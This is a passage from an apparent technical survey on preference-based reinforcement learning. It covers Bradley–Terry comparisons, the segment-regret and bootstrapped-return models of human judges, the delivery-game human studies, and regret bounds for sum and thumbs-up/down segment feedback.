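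Another remedy is to let the judge compare distributions of outcomes. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) describes a task with three possible trajectories, success, idling and a crash, and a distribution that mixes success with crashing. Ranking the three trajectories does not settle whether the mix is better than idling, so the judge has to compare those two directly. In the gamble above, a judge who weighs averages accepts equal odds if $r_{\text{win}}$ is 11 and refuses them if it is 9. Varying the odds also gives the size of $r_{\text{win}}$, because she is indifferent at a 47.6% chance of winning if it is 11 and at 52.6% if it is 9. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived numerical utilities from choices this way in the 1940s, and the method works even if the judge makes no mistakes. But a single clip cannot show a probability, so the query has to state the odds or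 show many runs of each option.

### The discount factor

If the judge discounts later rewards, the agent may also have to learn the discount factor $\gamma$. One-step clips cannot reveal it, with or without noise, because discounting only begins at the second step. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 5 now, or take nothing now and 10 on the next step. Waiting is worth 9 if $\gamma = 0.9$ but only 4 if $\gamma = 0.4$, so it is the better choice only in the first case. A judge shown one step at a time ranks 10 above 5 above 0 in both cases.

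Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known language models trained on human preferences used one-step segments. The remedy is for the designer to supply the discount factor, which the judge's answers do not provide, just as the designer supplies the zero after the end of an episode. Skalse and colleagues assume throughout that the agent knows the discount factor.

### How much ambiguity is harmless?

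Skalse and colleagues prove that if judges answer noisily according to the Bradley–Terry rule and compare all possible segments, unlimited answers determine the reward of every step that can occur. A constant shift is detectable in this setting because the segments may differ in length and may even be empty. For example, if a judge picks one road step over an empty segment 27% of the time, the step's reward must be −1. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens when clips have a minimum or maximum length, and Knox and colleagues find the failure when clips have equal length.

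If the judge compares only whole trajectories from the start, more ambiguity remains. The agent can then change the reward by potential shaping, which assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and replaces the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ with

$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

On the map, let $\Phi$ be 3 in the first mud cell and 0 everywhere else. Entering that cell now earns −1 instead of −4, and the next step into the second mud cell earns −7. The mud route still totals −1 − 7 + 10 = 2. The additions cancel along any complete run, so comparisons of complete runs cannot detect them, but a clip that stopped in the first mud cell would expose the change. Potential shaping also never changes which policies are best, as Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999.

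| What the judge compares | What unlimited answers leave open |
|---|---|
| All possible segments, with Bradley–Terry noise | rewards of impossible steps |
| Whole trajectories, with Bradley–Terry noise | potential shaping with equal $\Phi$ at every start; rewards of unreachable steps |
| Distributions of whole trajectories, without noise | the same, and the overall scale |
| All possible segments, without noise | at least the overall scale and rewards of impossible steps; in some tasks more |
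| Whole trajectories, without noise | at least potential shaping, scale and unreachable steps; the exact extent is unknown |

Only the error-free comparisons of single segments or trajectories, in the last two rows, can leave the optimal policy undetermined in the same environment. Skalse and colleagues conclude that the ambiguity in the other rows is harmless if the agent only needs an optimal policy in that environment.

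Using the learned reward elsewhere is riskier. If a new map opens a path that was blocked during learning, the earlier comparisons don't constrain the reward for taking it. Drago, Mussi and Metelli aim for a reward that is accurate across all states and actions, including those the best policy never visits, so that it transfers better to other tasks.

These theorems also require comparisons that link all the items, and *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that this classical requirement still matters for learned rewards. If a judge compares road with mud and sand with gravel, but never compares an item from one pair with an item from the other, the agent cannot tell whether sand is better than road. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that a learned reward can produce useful policies and still be a poor measure of what people value.

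### When are answers about whole runs enough?

When episodes have a fixed length, comparisons of complete runs can be enough for planning. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) studies an agent that learns from recorded runs and comparisons between them that follow the Bradley–Terry model. The comparisons cannot reveal a constant added to all returns, but that constant does not affect the choice of policy. Ren and Xie prove that the policy's regret shrinks towards zero as comparisons accumulate, provided the recorded runs cover what a good policy would do.

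The guarantee depends on the goal being a sum of step rewards. Ren and Xie also consider tasks that succeed only if every step does, where the agent sees one label for the whole run. In the worst case, the number of labelled runs the agent needs doubles with each extra step, because nearly every recorded run fails somewhere and the label does not show where. A 20-step task can then need on the order of a million labelled runs.

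A judge may also care about several things, such as speed and safety. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let the judge answer "incomparable" when each run is better on a different objective. They assume that each objective is a weighted sum of known features and that the compared runs differ in enough ways to separate the weights. With one objective, unlimited answers then determine the value of every run. With two, they don't determine which objective is which, and with three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit equally well. The answers still determine the sum of the objectives, so an agent that weights them equally finds the right policy. But an agent told to put safety ahead of speed might do the reverse, because the answers don't show which of its two learned scores is safety.

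## Do people judge a clip by the reward inside it?

The calculations so far have assumed that judges go by the reward they see inside a clip. Knox and colleagues think this is often wrong. In their example, two clips show a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading for the wall but has not hit it, so it has received no penalty. In the second, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped, and receives a small penalty. The first clip has the higher summed reward, but Knox and colleagues expect most people to prefer the second. In chess, every move earns 0 until the game ends, so before then a strong move and a blunder have the same summed reward.

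Their alternative is that judges respond to how good the decisions in a clip are.

### Segment regret

The optimal value of a state, $V^*(s)$, is the total reward an agent can expect from $s$ onwards if it always acts as well as possible. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total it can expect if it first takes action $a$ and then acts as well as possible. The difference $V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$ is what the agent gives up by choosing $a$, and it is 0 for the best action. Segment regret adds up these losses over a clip $\sigma$:

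$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t} \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big].$$

The judge still makes random errors of the Bradley–Terry kind, but now favours the clip with less regret:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A))}}.$$

The cells of the running map have these optimal values:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
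| Bottom row | 6 (start) | 7 | 10 | goal |

Two clips begin in the second cell of the top row. In clip E the agent moves two cells right along the road, and in clip F it moves left to the corner and then down to the start. Each clip contains two road steps and has a total reward of −2, so a judge who compares summed reward has no preference. Both moves in E are the best available, so its segment regret is 0. Each move in F gives up 2, because the agent loses 1 on the step and will lose 1 more coming back. Clip F therefore has a segment regret of 4, and a judge who compares segment regret picks E 98% of the time.

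When every move has a certain outcome, the intermediate values cancel and the formula becomes simpler:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(\text{first state}) - \big[\text{summed reward} + V^*(\text{last state})\big].$$

For clip F this gives 8 − (−2 + 6) = 4. The simpler form also shows that the two theories agree when two clips start in the same cell and end in cells of equal value. Clips A and B, from the earlier examples, share a starting cell and both end in cells worth 10. Their segment regrets are 0 and 3, and their summed rewards also differ by 3, so both theories predict that the judge picks A 95% of the time.

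When outcomes depend on chance, only the first formula gives a regret that luck doesn't affect. In the earlier choice between a safe 0 and a gamble that pays 9 or −10 with equal probability, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average, so taking it has a segment regret of 0.5 whether the agent wins or loses. The simpler form would give −9 for a win and 10 for a loss.

Segment regret is part of a theory about how judges choose, and is different from the policy regret used to measure the learner. A bad policy can produce clips with no segment regret. For example, an agent that cuts the corner on the map has a policy regret of 3, but a clip of its first three moves, which are all optimal, has a segment regret of 0.

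### Why these answers identify the best policies

Even an unlimited number of answers based on summed reward can leave the best policy undetermined. Knox and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when answers are based on segment regret. Every clip made up of optimal moves has a regret of 0, and every other clip has more. A reward function that reproduces all the judge's answer probabilities must rank the clips by regret in the same order, so the same clips have the lowest regret. Those clips contain the optimal moves in each state, which determine the optimal policies.

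The proof requires only that the judge picks the clip with less regret more than half the time, and is equally likely to pick either clip when their regrets are equal. It does not need the logistic formula, so a judge who never errs is as good as a noisy one. In the gamble above, she prefers the safe action if the reward for a win is 9. If it is 11, she prefers the gamble, even in a clip where the agent loses.

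The judge's choices also reveal a constant added to every step's reward. Suppose she compares two one-step clips from the start of the map, one going up to the road and one going right into the mud. Under the true rewards, going right has a segment regret of 3, so she picks the road clip 95% of the time. If an agent's reward estimates are all 3 too low, the mud route appears best and the road clip has a regret of 2. The agent then predicts that she will pick the road clip only 12% of the time, which her answers contradict.

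### The delivery study

To find out which theory describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and taught them a delivery game. The player drives a van around a 10-by-10 grid. Each move subtracts 1 from the reward on ordinary road and 2 on brick, a coin adds 1, and a roadblock subtracts 1. Reaching the destination adds 50 and hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either ends the episode. The instructions expressed the rewards in dollars, and the judges practised driving the van before they compared any clips.

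Each person then answered 40 to 50 queries. The researchers excluded "can't tell" answers and removed people who failed a comprehension test or preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep. This left 1,812 answers from 50 people. Bad driving is easy to spot in the game, but the best route is hard to work out. This makes the game a demanding test of segment regret, which assumes that judges can recognise optimal moves.

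The researchers first looked at pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward. Among these pairs, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position improved more from start to end, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. They would not have this preference if only the reward inside the clips mattered.

They then compared how well each theory predicted answers held out from fitting. They fitted only the scale of the rewards, which sets how often judges err. The average loss was 0.57 for segment regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the answer a person actually gave. Segment regret predicted answers better than summed reward, but it still left most of the variation in individual answers unexplained.

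The researchers had taught the judges the reward function. The study therefore shows how people turn known rewards into preferences, but it is weaker evidence about tasks where people have their own goals and may be unsure of them.

A robotics study, *Residual Reward Models* (2025), provides smaller evidence against the idea that people judge clips by summed reward. Its five volunteers were shown each clip's total reward as a guide for close calls. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower total, because behaviour that scores well can look clumsy or indirect. The study does not test segment regret, and five people are too few to show how common such choices are.

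### Learning rewards with each model

Fitting a reward function takes more computation with segment regret than with summed reward. Summed reward only requires adding up estimated rewards, but segment regret uses $V^*$ and $Q^*$, which depend on the best policy, and that policy can change whenever the reward estimate does. In principle, the agent has to solve the whole task again after each adjustment to the estimate.

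Knox and colleagues avoid this with an approximation based on successor features, which record how often a policy is expected to encounter each feature of the task. On the map, the road route from the start has four road steps and the goal, and the mud route has two mud steps and the goal. If a mud step is worth −4, the road route is worth 6 and the mud route 2, so the agent estimates the start's value as 6. If the agent changes mud to −1.5, the mud route is worth 7, and the estimate rises to 7. The agent counts the steps once, then only multiplies and compares for each new reward. The method requires a reward that is a weighted sum of features, and a stored set of policies that includes good ones for the rewards the agent will consider.

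The researchers tested both models on 100 randomly generated delivery maps, using simulated judges. Each model learned from judges who followed its own rule when comparing clips of three random moves. The segment regret model led to near-optimal policies more often at every number of answers tested, with or without noise. The difference was statistically significant in 86% of the comparisons. Because the judges were simulated, the experiment shows that answers based on segment regret would be more useful if people gave them, but not whether people do.

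The researchers divided the 1,812 human answers into training sets of different sizes. With about 180 or more answers per set, both models always produced near-optimal policies, although those from segment regret usually earned slightly more. With about 18 to 90 answers, segment regret produced near-optimal policies more often, so its practical advantage in this game was that it needed fewer answers.

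The near-tie on large training sets depended on extra queries the researchers had chosen to help summed reward, such as queries about clips in which the episode ended early.

### Getting people to follow a chosen model

A designer could also try to make judges' answers fit the model the agent uses. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in five experiments, mostly with the delivery game. They randomly assigned people to a control group or to a group steered towards one of the models. The reward function stayed the same, and the steering was meant to change only how people used it.

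In the first experiment, the screen showed each clip's summed reward or segment regret, without telling people to use it. This is a proof of concept, because a real system would not know the reward. In the second, people learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised on pairs with feedback. They learned summed reward as the "score so far", and segment regret as the "biggest possible final score", which is the score so far plus the best score still available after the clip. In the third, people had the same training but then judged clips from a new game, in which a spaceship travels to Earth.

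The fourth changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", the summed-reward group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the segment-regret group saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table gives the share of answers that an error-free version of each model predicted correctly.

| Method | People per group | Summed reward: control | Summed reward: steered | Segment regret: control | Segment regret: steered |
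|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | 39–43 | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, new game | 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Reworded question | 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying the numbers and training people in the same game worked for both models. Training for a new game and rewording the question worked only for summed reward. This may be partly because the control groups already followed segment regret fairly closely, which left less room for improvement. Fatigue may also have contributed. In the new game, people trained on segment regret found it harder to focus and rated themselves worse at the calculation than people trained on summed reward. They still agreed with their rule more often (6.6 against 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7).

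The control groups also provide a check on the earlier study. In all four experiments, segment regret predicted their answers better than summed reward did. In the training and question experiments, the control groups had seen only the score so far while practising, which, if anything, would have drawn them towards summed reward. The result also held in the new game, but this is not an independent replication because the researchers had all worked on the original study.

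Steering people usually improved the learned reward as well. One exception was training people to judge by summed reward in the same game. Their answers fitted the model better, but the agent often failed to learn a good policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspected that the data had too few clips in which the episode ended early, and performance improved when they added 50 simulated answers about such clips. Judges taught to follow summed reward therefore still need to be asked about the right clips.

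The training and question experiments had small groups, and many people failed the checks on understanding and attention. The researchers removed 19 of 49 people from the same-game training experiment and 33 of 60 from the question experiment, so the results apply to judges who understand the task well.

### Mistaking regret for reward

Most systems fit summed reward, whatever their judges actually do. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, worked out what such a system learns if its judges go by segment regret. The system looks for a number for each step such that the totals explain the answers. The numbers that do this are the optimal advantages,

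$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s),$$

which are the step's regret with the sign reversed. On the map, moving right along the road has an advantage of 0, moving left along it has −2, and stepping from the start into the mud has −3.

If the agent learns these numbers exactly, using them as rewards gives the same optimal policies as the true reward. The best action in each state earns 0 and all others earn less, so the agent gets the highest possible total, 0, only by always acting optimally. The agent can also learn faster, because it can tell immediately from each reward whether a move was good. In simulations on 100 maps, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience with the advantages than with the true reward, even when the advantages were estimates.

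Errors in the estimated rewards cause the trouble, especially an error in the constant that comparisons of equally long clips cannot determine. Suppose the agent's estimates are all 1.5 too high. Moving right along the road now earns 1.5 and moving back earns −0.5. Each round trip therefore earns 1, so the agent can collect more by pacing back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

Knox and colleagues predicted that such loops would determine when the mistake matters. If any loop has a positive total, the agent avoids ending the episode, which is harmful in a task it should finish. If all loops have negative totals, the agent tries to end the episode, which is harmful in a task it should continue. They compared this agent with one that takes the action with the highest estimated advantage and so is unaffected by the constant. In 1,080 runs on 90 small maps, the two agents performed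 differently in 75, and the prediction was right in 73 of those.

Showing judges clips that continue after the episode ends reduces the problem, as it does for summed reward. In the simulations, this brought the best estimate in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. Knox and colleagues conclude that the mistake explains why summed reward often works in practice, and warn that an arbitrary bias towards or against finishing remains common.

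Choosing the action with the highest advantage avoids the bias and requires no planning, but it leaves the agent with no reward function to use if the map changes. If a rockfall closed the road, the agent would still try to go that way based on its stored advantages, whereas an agent that had learned the penalty for mud could plan a new route.

The same analysis offers another interpretation of some language models trained on human preferences. Their developers fit a score to single replies, then train the model to produce high-scoring replies without considering later turns of the conversation. Ignoring later turns needs a justification if the score is a reward. If the score is instead an optimal advantage, it already includes the effect of those turns, so choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct.

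### Mistaking value for reward

A similar mistake can be much more harmful. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) consider a judge who adds the value of the last state to the reward inside the clip. The agent assumes the judge compares only summed reward, and fits a reward function that depends only on the state. They prove that if the clips are single moves from a shared starting state, and the comparisons link all the states, the fitted reward equals the value function plus a constant. An optimal advantage subtracts the value of the state the agent is already in, so staying in a good state earns nothing extra. A reward that depends only on the state cannot subtract this value, so the agent is rewarded again for every step it stays there.

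Their example has three states. The agent waits in an ordinary state, with a small chance on each step of reaching a stepping stone. The stepping stone gives a reward of −1 per step, and from there the agent can move to the goal, which gives a large reward and returns it to the ordinary state. Suppose the chance is 1 in 15 and the goal is worth 20. An agent that always moves on to the goal averages about 1.1 per step. If the ordinary state has value 0, the stepping stone has a value of about 16.8 and the goal about 18.9. An agent that treats these values as rewards stays on the stepping stone forever, because leaving would lead to a long wait in the ordinary state, where it would receive 0 per step. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible result.

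With longer clips, the fitted reward mixes reward and value. In this example, even a slight mixture causes the failure if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to reach again. Marklund and colleagues see the same pattern in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player must climb a ladder to get a key. An agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of the ladder, where it kept collecting estimated reward for being close to success.

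### What if the judge does not know the best policy?

Segment regret assumes that the judge knows optimal behaviour well enough to prefer it. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that people often want an AI system because they cannot work out the best decisions themselves. In their example, a robot has to reach a treasure on a grid. The judge wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, so she prefers a clip in which it heads left. An agent that assumes she knows the real grid will infer a large reward at the left edge.

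They propose that judges go by the bootstrapped return,

$$\text{summed reward} + V(\text{last state}),$$

where $V$ is the judge's own estimate of what will follow, right or wrong. The agent fits the reward and $V$ together. The judge's mistaken belief then appears as a high $V$ at the left edge, and the estimated reward can still be correct. Marklund and Van Roy compare what unlimited answers would achieve under each pairing of judge and learner, assuming that the agent knows how the environment works. The table shows whether the learned reward is guaranteed to match the judge's goals.

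| The judge goes by | Agent fits summed reward | Agent fits segment regret | Agent fits bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | yes | no | yes |
| Segment regret, correct beliefs | yes | yes | yes |
| Segment regret, mistaken beliefs | no | no | no |
| Bootstrapped return | no | no | yes |

The bootstrapped return succeeds in the most cases, but the agent must also estimate $V$ for every state. On a 5-by-5 grid, Marklund and Van Roy simulated two judges with the same goal, one of whom believed the robot could pass through the outer walls. The agent recovered the shared reward from either judge's answers, but needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce its typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when the two clips ended in the same state, because the two values of $V$ cancel.

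Other researchers ask what the judge imagines the agent will do after the clip. According to *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), answers based on segment regret can lead to catastrophically bad policies when the trained agent is not optimal. Suppose the shortest route crosses a narrow bridge. A judge who imagines a perfect agent prefers clips that head for the bridge, but a clumsy agent trained on her answers may fall off. The paper's model instead uses the judge's beliefs about what the agent will be able to do.

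*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) assumes that the judge estimates what the policy she is watching will do next. On the map, clip F ends at the start, which is worth 6 to an agent that then takes the road. If the judge expects this agent to go straight through the mud, she counts only 2, so the gap between clips E and F grows from 4 to 8. Under this assumption, she has to extrapolate from what she sees, but she doesn't need to know the best route, and her estimate can be somewhat wrong.

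*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) raises a related problem. A learner that assumes all clips come from an optimal policy may attribute a bad result to bad luck when a bad policy caused it. The paper therefore redefines regret to account for the policy that produced each clip. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts this approach to language models.

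The human studies can distinguish only some of these theories. When moves are deterministic and both clips start in the same state, segment regret and bootstrapped return give identical predictions for a judge with correct beliefs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues came closest to separating them in their fifth experiment, which added tunnels that moved the van to a random tunnel elsewhere on the grid. Segment regret scored the decision to enter a tunnel, while the other model scored where the van actually came out. In the control group of ten people, segment regret predicted 65.9% of answers correctly and the other model 67.8%. Rewording the question to favour either model did not significantly move people towards it.

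## How do noise and clip length affect learning?

A judge can also give feedback on a single clip, or segment, instead of comparing two, and noise affects each kind of answer differently. In sum feedback, she reports the segment's summed reward with random error. In binary segment feedback, she gives the segment a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The usual model makes the chance of a thumbs up a logistic function of the summed reward, so a segment that totals 0 gets a thumbs up half the time. In a comparison under the Bradley–Terry rule, the chance that she prefers one segment depends only on the difference between the two totals.

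| Kind of answer | Clip A (total −3) | Clip B (total −6) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum feedback | a number near −3 | a number near −6 |
| Binary segment feedback | thumbs up 4.7% of the time | thumbs up 0.25% of the time |
| Comparison | preferred 95% of the time | preferred 5% of the time |

Both clips nearly always get a thumbs down, so thumbs ratings barely distinguish them. But unlike comparisons of equally long clips, ratings of single clips reveal a constant added to the reward at every step. If every step's reward were 2 higher, clip A would total 3 and get a thumbs up 95% of the time.

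### Recovering step rewards from totals

Suppose the judge reports the total reward for each of three segments. The agent has a record of which cells it entered, so each total gives it an equation: the number of road steps times the road reward, plus the number of mud steps times the mud reward, should equal the reported total, apart from the error.

| Segment | Road steps | Mud steps | True total | Reported total | Fitted total |
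|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the road | 3 | 0 | −3 | −3.4 | −3.2 |
| Along the road, then into the mud | 2 | 1 | −6 | −5.7 | −6.1 |
| Through the mud, then up to the road | 1 | 2 | −9 | −9.2 | −9.0 |

No pair of step rewards fits all three reports exactly. Least squares picks the pair with the smallest sum of squared errors, which is −1.07 for road and −3.97 for mud. In general the estimate is

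$$\hat r = (N^\top N + \lambda I)^{-1} N^\top y,$$

where each row of $N$ lists the visit counts for one segment, $y$ lists the reported totals, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a small penalty that keeps the estimate finite when the segments do not separate the terrains.

If each step has an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the variances add, so the total for $L$ steps has an error with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{L}$. With $\sigma = 1$, that is about 1.7 for three steps and 10 for a hundred. The total grows in proportion to $L$, so the error shrinks relative to it.

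Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, used this estimator for an agent that receives one total score per episode, so people don't have to score every step.

Their first algorithm is optimistic, meaning it picks the policy with the highest estimated return plus a bonus for uncertainty. When the agent knows the transition probabilities, the cumulative regret is at most about $SAH\sqrt{K}$, ignoring logarithms, for $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps and $K$ episodes. But finding the optimistic policy is computationally hard. Their second algorithm uses Thompson sampling, which draws a random reward function from a distribution around the estimate and plans as if it were correct. This needs only ordinary planning, but the bound rises to $(SA)^{3/2}H\sqrt{K}$. If the agent must also learn the transitions, the bound becomes $S^2A^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt{K}$.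 In all three cases, running four times as many episodes doubles the bound on total regret, so the bound on average regret per episode halves.

These results depend on the visit counts. Zhuo and colleagues showed in 2026 that an agent that sees the total reward but not its own trajectory can face regret that grows exponentially with episode length, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

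### Why more totals barely help

In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) divided each episode of $H$ steps into $m$ equal segments to study how $m$ affects regret. With $m = 1$ the agent gets one feedback signal for the whole episode, and with $m = H$ it gets one for every step, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Under sum feedback, increasing the number of segments makes almost no difference to regret.

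This is because the agent gets $m$ times as many reports, but each covers a stretch only $1/m$ as long and so constrains the episode's total less, and these two effects cancel. Take an episode of 100 steps on a single terrain, with an error of 1 on each step. One report on the whole episode has an error of 10, or 0.1 per step. A hundred reports on single steps have an error of 1 each, and their average also has an error of 0.1.

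When there are several terrains, shorter segments make them easier to tell apart. But to choose a policy, the agent only needs to predict the totals of whole episodes. If the reported totals are about 6 for the road route and 2 for the mud route, it can pick the road without knowing how much a step on either terrain changes the total.

The cancellation also depends on errors arising step by step. If a person's error were 1 per report regardless of segment length, a single report on all 100 steps would have an error of only 0.01 per step, and splitting the episode into shorter segments would make the estimate worse.

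To prove the result, Du and colleagues designed an algorithm called E-LinUCB. It first computes a mix of exploratory policies whose segments measure every combination of step rewards adequately, and runs them for a fixed number of episodes. It then fits the rewards by least squares and chooses policies optimistically, as Efroni and colleagues did. With known transitions and many episodes, its regret is at most about $SA\sqrt{HK}$, which improves on the earlier bound by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$. The number of segments appears in the new bound only inside a logarithm.

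Du and colleagues also proved that on some tasks every algorithm has a regret of at least order $\sqrt{SAHK}$, whatever $m$ is. The upper and lower bounds depend on $H$, $m$ and $K$ in the same way, but they differ in how they depend on the number of states and actions. When the agent also has to learn the transitions, the upper bound is higher, but $m$ still hardly matters.

### Why thumbs need short segments

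Under binary segment feedback, the number of segments matters a great deal. If every step's reward lies between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$, the regret bound contains the factor

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{2m}\right),$$

which falls quickly as $m$ rises.

The factor comes from the slope of the logistic (sigmoid) function. At a total of 0 the slope is 0.25, so raising the total by 0.1 lifts the chance of a thumbs up from 50% to about 52.5%. At a total of 5 the slope is about 0.0066, and the same increase lifts the chance only from 99.33% to 99.39%. Almost every segment then gets a thumbs up, so the feedback barely distinguishes a good segment from a slightly better one. The same happens with thumbs down at −5.

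The number of answers needed to measure a total with a given precision is proportional to 1 divided by the slope, so the agent needs about 38 times as many answers when the total is 5 as when it is 0. For a fixed number of answers, the error grows with the square root of 1 divided by the slope. Far from 0, the slope is close to $e^{-x}$ for a total of size $x$, so the error grows like $e^{x/2}$. The largest total a segment can have is $x = H r_{\max}/m$, which gives the factor in the bound.

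For episodes of 100 steps with $r_{\max} = 0.5$, the numbers are as follows.

| Segments $m$ | Steps per segment | Largest total | Slope there | Factor in the regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | $2 \times 10^{-22}$ | $7 \times 10^{10}$ |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 0.00005 | 148 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 0.0066 | 12 |
| 20 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.070 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.235 | 1.3 |

SegBiTS, the algorithm behind the bound, estimates the rewards by logistic regression on all the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback so far. It then adds random noise to the estimate, with more noise where the estimate is less certain, and follows the best policy for the noisy rewards. This is again Thompson sampling, and its regret grows with $\sqrt{K}$. A second version handles unknown transitions, and its bound contains the same exponential factor.

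No algorithm can avoid this factor in the worst case. Du and colleagues constructed tasks in which one action leads to a state that earns $r_{\max}$ at every step, while the others lead to a state that earns slightly less. Both outcomes get a thumbs up almost every time. For any constant $c$ between 0 and ½, every algorithm's regret on such tasks is at least of the order of

$$\exp\!\left(\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - c\right)\frac{H\,r_{\max}}{m}\right)\sqrt{SAmK}$$

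once there are enough episodes. This bound also contains $\sqrt{m}$, so the benefit of cutting finer runs out. In the example above, $\sqrt{m}$ times the exponential factor is about 16 at $m = 20$, 12 at $m = 50$ and 13 at $m = 100$. Going from 20 to 100 thumbs per episode would cost the judge five times as much work for little gain.

Du and colleagues tested both kinds of feedback in simulation, with the values of $H$ and $r_{\max}$ used in the table and 20 runs per setting. The thumbs task had nine states, four of them good and four bad. The best action led to a good state with probability 0.9, and the other actions did so with probability 0.1. Over 30,000 episodes, regret fell rapidly as $m$ rose, and it increased very sharply as $m$ dropped from 20 to 1. The totals task had only three states and 1,000 episodes, because the algorithms for totals are slow to compute. Regret in this task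 stayed almost the same for small $m$ and fell slightly for large $m$.

The factor of $7 \times 10^{10}$ cannot appear in such a simulation, because no episode can lose more than 100, so 30,000 episodes can lose at most 3 million. The lower bound for $m = 1$ also applies only after a number of episodes that grows like $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. In practice, a factor this large means the agent learns almost nothing from thumbs on whole episodes when every policy earns a large total. Thumbs remain informative even for long segments if totals stay near 0.

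An agent could instead try to collect as many thumbs up as possible, which Du and colleagues describe as the goal of earlier work that used thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of whole episodes. This can favour behaviour with a lower average reward. Behaviour that always earns a total reward of 1 gets a thumbs up 73% of the time, while behaviour that earns 10 or −6 with equal probability averages 2 but gets a thumbs up only 50% of the time. Du and colleagues therefore use thumbs only as evidence about the reward, and the agent maximises the reward itself.

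### Large state spaces and unequal segments

A table of rewards for every state and action is impractical when there are many states. Liu and colleagues extended the analysis to linear function approximation, where the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features and the transition probabilities depend on the same features. The bounds then contain $d$ instead of the number of states. Under sum feedback with known transitions, the upper and lower bounds are both of order $d\sqrt{HK}$, ignoring logarithms, and essentially do not depend on $m$. Under binary feedback, both bounds again contain the exponential factor, and the lower bound no longer needs the constant $c$.

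Liu and colleagues also let the agent look at its trajectory before deciding where to cut it. The regret bound for thumbs then includes a sum to which each segment of length $\ell$ contributes roughly $e^{\ell r_{\max}}$, so one long segment can make up most of the total. With $r_{\max} = 0.5$, two segments of ten steps contribute about 300 in total, while segments of five and fifteen steps contribute about 1,820. Equal lengths give the lowest bound for a given number of segments. They leave open whether a better algorithm could benefit from unequal segments, for example by using the features of the states visited.

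The simulations used episodes of 24 steps with $r_{\max} = 0.1$, for which the exponential factor is only 3.3 with one segment per episode ($m = 1$) and 1.05 with 24 segments ($m = 24$). Regret from thumbs feedback still fell substantially as $m$ rose, while regret from totals changed little. With four or six segments per episode, segments of equal length gave the lowest regret.

### From thumbs to comparisons

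These theorems concern answers about one segment and do not transfer directly to comparisons. Two clips with total rewards of 50 and 51 both get a thumbs up practically every time, but a judge who compares them prefers the second 73% of the time. Comparisons saturate when the difference between the two totals is large, so long clips cause trouble only if their totals are far apart.

Suppose one clip is all road and the other is all mud, and the agent is estimating how much worse a mud step is than a road step. On the running map the difference is 3 per step. The judge picks the road 95% of the time with one-step clips and 99.8% of the time with two-step clips. The agent would need about 4.6 times as many answers with two-step clips as with one-step clips to estimate the difference equally well.

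If mud were only 0.3 worse per step, the judge would pick the better of two one-step clips 57% of the time, which is close to a coin toss. Eight-step clips would require a twentieth as many answers as one-step clips, but twenty-step clips would require five times as many as eight-step clips. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the most informative gap for this purpose is about 2.4, at which the judge picks the better clip 92% of the time.

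The best clip length therefore depends on reward differences that the agent has yet to learn, and on what the agent needs to know. If it only needs to learn which terrain is worse, longer clips always help because the judge makes fewer mistakes. This calculation leaves out the time a person needs to watch and understand a clip.

### Asking how much better

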